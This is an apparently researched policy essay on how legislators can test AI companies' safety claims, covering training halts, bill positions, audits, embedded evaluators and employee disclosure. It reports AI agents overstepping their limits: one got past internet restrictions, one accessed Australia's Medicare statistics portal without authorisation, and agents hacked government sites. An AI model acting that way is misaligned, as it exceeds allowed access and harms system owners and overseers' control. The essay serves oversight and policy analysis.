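OpenAI halted work several times in 2026. In August it stopped some internal work on its new model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. According to its own *Path to Astra*, it also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. After an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic announced narrower measures in August, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

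These acts were expensive, and a company that only wanted to sound careful could have published another essay instead. But motives other than fear of extinction could also explain them. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, exposing OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations while it was preparing to sell shares. Customers also don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been ordinary quality control. Suppose a company whose leaders feared extinction would halt training after such incidents 90% of the time, and one that worried only about lawsuits and customers would do so 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which would raise a listener's confidence that the fear is real from 50% to 56%.

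A halt would be better evidence if no one outside the company knew about the danger, or if the halt lasted after press coverage had died down. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google. A joint pause agreed before an accident would be hard to explain as an attempt to repair one company's reputation.

Anthropic's most important reversal was in the opposite direction. In February 2026, it removed its pledge to halt from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic cited the danger of less careful rivals, which is also the reason developers who warn about AI usually give for building it at all.

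The change took effect on 24 February. Twelve days earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced its first $20 million for Public First Action and warned that powerful systems could take harmful actions outside their users' control. A company might drop its own promise and pay to promote rules for all companies because it thinks restraint works only when everyone is bound by it, or because it wants to keep up with its rivals while appearing responsible. Dropping the promise is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders fear extinction. It is much stronger evidence about how reliable pledges are, because a company gives up nothing by promising to stop until it comes close to having to keep the promise.

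OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on bills were a poor guide to their conduct in 2026. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 but announced the broader halts, while Anthropic, which had the better record on both bills, withdrew its promise to halt. The comparison does not show that either company was simply the more sincere.

### Belief or commercial position

All six developers or their leaders took a side on SB 1047, which allows a rough test of whether beliefs or business interests determine their positions. If beliefs do, those who warn of extinction should support the bill and those who dismiss the risk should oppose it. If business interests do, anyone whose business the bill would burden should oppose it.

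| Developer | Belief predicts | Interest predicts | Actual position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Support | Oppose | Opposed |
| Google | Support | Oppose | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Support | Oppose | Qualified support after amendments |
| xAI | Support | Oppose | Musk supported it |
| Meta | Oppose | Oppose | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Oppose | Opposed |

Each hypothesis gets four of the six cases right if Anthropic's qualified support counts as support and Hassabis's signature counts as Google's belief. Coin-toss guesses would do at least that well 34% of the time. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, so those two cases can't distinguish between them. Each hypothesis gets two of the other four right.

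A more elaborate commercial explanation fits all six companies, but it is weak evidence because anyone can devise one once the companies' positions are known. In 2024 Anthropic and xAI were smaller than OpenAI and Google, and could gain from a law that slowed the leaders. Meta gave its models away, which the bill would have made riskier, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in companies that feared the cost. If someone tried ten unrelated explanations, each no better than a coin toss at predicting a company's position, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one would fit all six. Six companies that react to one another and hire each other's staff can't support a statistical claim about either belief or interest.

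Changes within one company are more useful because some things stay constant. Altman was already warning of extinction in 2015. His company opposed a safety bill in 2024, lobbied against a weaker one in 2025 and asked for mandatory rules in 2026. A belief he held throughout can't explain that change by itself. By 2026, the Hugging Face attack had happened, public opinion had shifted and a sale of shares was planned. The technology had also changed. If Altman's warnings were sincere, this might have made him think the danger was closer, and that belief would be part of the explanation.

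Companies seem to support rules more readily when the rules cost them little. Anthropic supported SB 1047 once legislators had softened it. Meta praised SB 53 after it became law. OpenAI asked California to require monitoring that it had already started paying for. A leader's fear of extinction may help determine whether a company supports regulation at all, while cost seems to matter more for which version it will accept.

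A legislator who wants better evidence could add to a bill a clause that would be costly for a company whose leaders warn about AI's dangers, and see what the company does before the vote. For example, Anthropic's July proposal would let governments block the deployment of a dangerous model, but Barnett argues that restraint becomes far harder once such a model exists, because no one can prove that every copy has been deleted. The speed limits in Amodei's November essay go further. The legislator could draft a clause that lets a public body stop Anthropic's next training run, and ask the company's lobbyists for their position in writing.

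## Checking a company's claims without relying on its word

A public body can't sensibly decide whether to stop a training run unless it knows what the models have been doing, and often only the company knows that. A legislator who distrusts a company therefore still needs information from it, and she needs ways of getting that information that work even if the company's leaders have aims she rejects.

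### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on Services Australia's statistics portal. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

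| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
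| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | 97 |

The government's own systems had missed the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that there was no notification until 10 September. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the access for the first 54 days either. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the company says it found out in August, during a review it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

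A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days between 12 August and OpenAI's email. Counted from 12 August, the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 would have expired two weeks before the email. But SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a markedly higher risk of catastrophe, so it might not cover this one. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the incident's impact "relatively minor". Legislators who want early warnings would have to set a lower threshold, because an agent that gets around a refusal on a harmless website might also do so on a dangerous one. To shorten the 54 days before 12 August, they would have to make companies monitor their agents.

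The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A duty to report accomplishes little unless an official is responsible for reading the reports.

OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Once Australia knew where to look, it could begin its own forensic investigation to check that claim.

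### Reports, audits, evaluators and employees

Legislators have four main ways to use what a company knows while trusting it less.

| Method | What someone checks | Who checks it | If the company lies | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory reports | Incidents and safety plans | A state agency | It risks fines and lawsuits | The company may not know, or may call an incident too small to report |
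| Outside audits | Whether practice matches the plan and the law | A professional auditor | The auditor may find conflicting records and refuse to approve | The company usually picks and pays the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, training records and what staff say | Researchers working inside the company | They may notice and publish | The company sets the limits of their access |
| Protected disclosure | Whatever an employee has seen | A regulator or prosecutor | An insider can contradict it | Each employee sees only part, and may be mistaken |

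Penalties make a report more credible only if they are large enough. Suppose admitting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost business, and the company sees a one-in-four chance of getting caught if it keeps quiet. Keeping quiet is then cheaper unless the fine exceeds $80 million. SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation, so the main deterrent has to be the fear of a scandal. Lawsuits can add to that fear, since a state that sues can usually demand internal documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

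Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits of developers of the most advanced models, and California's AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps the public identify auditors, but a registered auditor may still want to please the company that hires him. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Auditing an AI company takes much more judgement than measuring pollution, but a legislature could also have AI auditors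 paid from a central fund.

An auditor's work is also easier to judge if readers can see its revisions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risk from AI-run research. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

### Embedded evaluators so far

Amodei and Altman each promised in September 2026 to let outside examiners work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally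 privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is checking a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners answer to the regulator, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity company, objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork.

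A small team can still find a lot if it chooses what to read. Suppose a company has 10,000 records, 20 of which show something alarming, and the team has time to read 500. If the team picks the 500 at random, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the alarming ones. If the company picks the 500, the chance could be zero. So a legislator should care more about who selects the records than about whether the team has six members or twelve.

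OpenAI's arrangements, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
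- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire is the hardest to call independent. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* relays a report that OpenAI had discussed buying the company that summer for more than $5 billion. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire.

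Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but those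 terms come from Apollo's own announcement.

Apollo's right to disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm information partly makes up for these limits. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may report a refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A legislator can then treat the refusal as she would treat a company's decision to withhold test results.

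Evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The Los Angeles Times credits Transluce with revealing that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Transluce now works at OpenAI with the company's consent, and would need that consent again to return. Nobody has shown that this dependence softens its findings, but a law giving evaluators a right of entry would remove the temptation to soften them.

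### Protected disclosure by employees

At least part of OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare access 29 days before Australia did. If one of them had thought the company was taking too long, a safe way to tell a regulator might have let Australia find out weeks earlier.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which leaves out most engineers. An engineer who notices by chance that a model has got around its restrictions would have to rely on more general employment law.

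Relying on employee tips is the only one of the four methods that can work when the company's managers have agreed to hide something. It is also the least regular, because a regulator can't schedule tips. An employee with a grievance or half the facts may also raise a false alarm. The regulator can treat a tip as a reason to check the records, and wait to see them before punishing anyone.

All four methods start from evidence that the company creates or keeps. Barnett describes a stricter regime, in which governments would put large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres and check that nobody used them for prohibited training. He thinks governments wouldn't need this if they accepted much lower assurance, for example by basing rules on companies' own safety reports. Chip monitoring could detect a secret training run but would not have detected an agent reading files in Canberra.

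### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promise would face no penalty under the accord, but it could still be in trouble if it had misled investors.

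The accord may have had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned it when they announced their evaluators. But Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly meets the accord while falling well short of what Altman had promised on his own 17 days earlier. If he is right, the accord requires less than a signatory had already offered.

Companies can also reinterpret voluntary promises on their own. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would define its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level of safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had not yet published everything the 2023 promise required for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The revision may have been an improvement, but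 a company that wants to change a legal duty must first persuade a legislature in public.

### Evidence in public comments

Companies also give officials information through public comments. An American agency that proposes a rule normally has to invite written comments and consider them. Critics of the industry fear that companies use their technical knowledge to overwhelm officials at this stage.

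*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study from the University of Washington, tested whether business commenters supply more evidence than others. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They dropped short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

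| Commenter | Citations compared with business |
| --- | --- |
| University | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which may mean companies leave the legal argument to the groups that represent them.

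Companies weren't unusually prone to citing themselves either. More than half of all organisations and people in the sample did so at least once, and 38 of them, including universities and civil society groups, produced 55% of the self-citations. But when companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with studies, at least in this channel. Officials also have to take more on trust when they read business comments, because claims without sources are harder to check. An agency could ask commenters to attach evidence for any factual claim about their own systems.

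The study counts citations without examining what they support, so ten irrelevant papers score higher than one decisive test result. It doesn't record what was on the websites, some of which may have hosted serious technical reports, and it doesn't show whether any comment changed a rule. Companies have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying and testimony, and may save their best material for those.

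### What no inspection can settle

Better evidence can narrow disagreements about p and r, but no evaluator can determine the right value of L, the loss if extinction happens, from a company's files. The public should decide whether human survival should be the goal, because everyone would bear the loss and knowing how to train a model gives nobody a better claim to choose for everyone else. Sutton or Faggella may try to persuade voters to support succession, as anyone may with an unpopular cause. But it would be unfair for them to settle the matter by building the successor first, or by presenting a choice about values as technical advice.

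That gives the legislator a reason to want advisers to disclose their values. Many legislatures already require their members to declare shareholdings, and she could similarly ask advisers to declare whether they would accept AI replacing humanity.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Experiments on financial conflicts of interest suggest that declaring them can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had university students estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who had examined it more closely sent them a suggested figure. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was too high.

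| What advisers earned money for | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 |

Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to inflate their suggestions by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more than those who didn't, but not enough, so they made worse estimates and earned less. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

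The three researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but others have not always found it. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters used a different advice game and found that disclosure made no significant difference to honesty or trust. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that required disclosure helped when advisers could choose to avoid a conflict, because it made them more likely to do so.

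Unlike the students estimating coins, a committee has staff, opposing witnesses and time to think. Even so, a legislator shouldn't assume she will know how much to discount what an adviser says just because he has told her what he wants.

### Whether advisers should declare their view of replacement

The best argument for a declaration is that an adviser's view of replacement can change his recommendation at least as much as his shareholdings can. In the earlier example, an adviser whose L was zero opposed the bill no matter how high the risk was. It would be odd to make him report $5,000 of Nvidia shares but not his view of replacement. A rule for everyone would also spare the legislator from singling out people known for their views.

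But nobody can check a belief against a broker's records, so an adviser could lie about it with little risk of being caught. The benefit that Sah and Loewenstein found would probably not carry over either, because an adviser can sell shares to avoid declaring them but can't get rid of a belief that way. A yes-or-no form would also fail to separate advisers who expect humans to be replaced from those who accept it.

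Freedom of conscience is a more serious objection. Some people consider what should become of humanity to be close to a religious question, and the US Constitution forbids religious tests for public office. A witness holds no office, but a government that keeps a register of its advisers' beliefs about human destiny could misuse it, or later add questions about other beliefs. Defenders of a declaration can answer that advisers have volunteered to influence a law about human survival, so asking them about that subject is hardly intrusive. This is a fair defense of asking one relevant question, but a much weaker defense of keeping a permanent public register.

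The legislator can get most of the benefit of asking witnesses about their beliefs by asking about their advice instead. She could require every adviser to say how his recommendation would change if preventing human extinction had to come first. A successionist could answer without revealing his beliefs, and she could compare his reasoning with that of other experts. If he said nothing would change, he would have to defend his advice on the facts.

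Some officials decide in private which models are safe enough to release, and governments already ask them about their finances and foreign contacts before appointing them. Asking about their views on human extinction would be easier to justify during this vetting than at a public hearing, because the vetting officer could keep the matter confidential.
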